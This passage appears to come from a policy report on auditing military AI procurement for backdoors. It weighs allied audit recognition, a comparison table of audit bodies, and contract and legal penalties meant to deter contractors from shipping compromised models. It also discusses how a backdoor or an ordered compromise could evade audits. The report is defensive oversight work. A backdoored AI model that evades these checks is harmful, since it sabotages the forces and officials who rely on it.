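Allies could recognise one another's audits, as they already do for more ordinary goods. Under a NATO agreement on quality assurance, government inspectors in the supplier's country can check a delivery on behalf of the buying country. More than 30 countries also recognise security certificates under the Common Criteria, up to a certain level of scrutiny. Countries with few AI specialists would gain a great deal from the audits of countries with many. Foreign audits would also help if a minister had ordered a compromise, because the minister couldn't order a foreign auditor to keep quiet about it.

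But the foreign government may have ordered the compromise. For decades the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged cipher machines to more than 100 countries, including India and members of NATO. An audit by the US or West German government would presumably have found nothing wrong.

Accepting each other's certificates can also make allies less likely to find a backdoor. Suppose three allies each use a different scan, each scan detects half of all backdoors, and their misses are independent. Together the three scans would detect 87.5% of backdoors. If one ally scans and the other two accept its certificate, they would detect 50%. Allies would therefore do better to share evidence and divide the scanning methods among themselves than to accept each other's verdicts.

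| Arrangement | Expertise | Clearances | Conflict of interest | Speed | Compromise ordered from inside the ministry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer audits | Strong on supply, weak on AI | In place | Wants its own project to succeed | Hours for an emergency, if staff are free | Likely to miss it or keep quiet |
| A separate government body audits | Strong on AI if it can pay for it | Manageable | Depends on government for its budget | Slow once a queue forms | Can find it only if the minister doesn't control the body |
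| Accredited firms audit | Strong but uneven | Slow to obtain | Wants repeat business | Fast for unclassified work | May find it, but the ministry sets the scope |
| Allies recognise audits | Widest pool | Hard for the most secret systems | May spy on its partners | Fast once agreed, after years of talks | Hard for the minister to silence, if the ally had full access |

The most promising design combines a separate government body with accredited firms. The body would assign the firms at random, pay them from a levy on AI contracts and have its own staff recheck a share of their work. The air force would keep the jobs it does best, such as counting stock and running exercises. A small country could buy the same service from an ally and add one scan of its own.

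Even with that design, a government body under the defence minister could pass every other test in the table and still fail the one in the last column, so its head should have a fixed term and the right to report to the legislature without asking permission. An official outside the ministry should have to approve any cut to its staff. A president or prime minister who wanted the compromise might still get round these safeguards, but doing so would require more people to take part and stay silent.

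### Enforcement

The easiest penalty to impose is refusing delivery, and it works best before the air force depends on the product. The contract should make the audit a condition of acceptance for the first version and for each update. Under the standard American clause for inspecting supplies, acceptance is final except for fraud, serious mistakes that amount to fraud, and latent defects, meaning faults that a reasonable inspection would not have revealed. A well-hidden trigger seems to qualify as a latent defect, but if the air force had the weights and never scanned them, the contractor could argue that a reasonable inspection would have found it. The air force could then lose its remedy against the contractor, as well as the warning a scan might have given.

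Withholding payment is gentler, and officials are more willing to use it. The Pentagon can hold back 5% of certain payments when one of a contractor's business systems, such as accounting or purchasing, has a significant deficiency, and up to 10% when several do. Holdbacks of that size might be too small to deter AI contractors from skipping checks. Suppose a contractor saves $200,000 by not checking its training data, and an audit has a 50% chance of detecting this. The contractor would have to lose more than $400,000 if caught for skipping the checks to be unprofitable on average. A 10% holdback on $3 million of payments is $300,000, and the contractor gets it back once it has fixed the problem.

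False-claims liability is much heavier. Under the False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 after contractors sold the Union army defective supplies, a company that knowingly or recklessly makes a false claim for federal money owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. If the ordering agent proved worthless, the $3 million contract could cost the contractor $9 million. Even a 5% chance of that is an expected loss of $450,000, more than the $200,000 saving. The act also applies to "other transactions".

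The law also gives a whistleblower who brings a successful case between 15% and 30% of the money recovered, here between $1.35 million and $2.7 million. That sum would compensate an engineer who lost their career by exposing false training records. Britain has no equivalent law, so the MOD would have to rely on its contract and on ordinary fraud cases.

A false-claims case requires a false statement, which is another reason to ask bidders for signed statements at tender. A subcontractor that truthfully writes "unknown" beside its base model's training data has not made one, even if the model turns out to be compromised. The cases are also slow. The contractor MORSECORP settled about four years after it reported its inflated score. The government can also usually end a whistleblower's suit. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2023 that the Justice Department may join such a case and have it dismissed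 over the whistleblower's objection, which could protect a minister who had ordered the compromise.

The last resort is to exclude a supplier from government contracts. American debarment normally lasts up to three years and covers the whole federal government, and British ministers keep a central debarment list. A small subcontractor would dread this, but a company that supplies one of the three models on GenAI.mil might not, because the department would be reluctant to lose one of them. To make the threat believable, buyers should keep a second supplier, or at least practise working without the first. The exclusion of Anthropic over a contract dispute shows that a ministry can also use this power for purposes unrelated to sabotage. Someone outside the ministry should confirm the technical finding before an exclusion takes effect, except in an emergency lasting a few weeks.

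Financial penalties on a contractor do little to deter a saboteur working for a foreign intelligence service, who does not care about the contractor's profits. They mainly give honest companies a reason to look for saboteurs. A contractor that promptly reports a backdoor in its own product should therefore pay much less than one that waits for the auditor to find it, because otherwise the safest course for a company is not to look.

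These tools don't work against the ministry, which can't fine or debar itself, but a legislature has other tools that do. Congress used the 2026 act to limit spending on a major command-and-control project until the Secretary supplied a framework for measuring progress. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) reports that the Senate's version of the 2027 act would restrict officials' travel until they met certain objectives. Travel restrictions may seem minor, but officials notice them.

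Congress also has a model for reporting when safeguards are overruled. Under the 2026 act, the Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 30 days when it waives its policy on autonomous weapons. The notice must be unclassified, with a secret annex if necessary, and must state the reason for the waiver, the system it covers and how long it is expected to last. Basumallik and colleagues suggest requiring another notice whenever a waiver runs past its expected end.

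The same rule would suit AI audits. An official who put the ordering agent into service against the auditor's advice would have 30 days to tell the committee why and for how long. The auditor should also notify the committee separately, because an official who was hiding something would be unlikely to report the decision.
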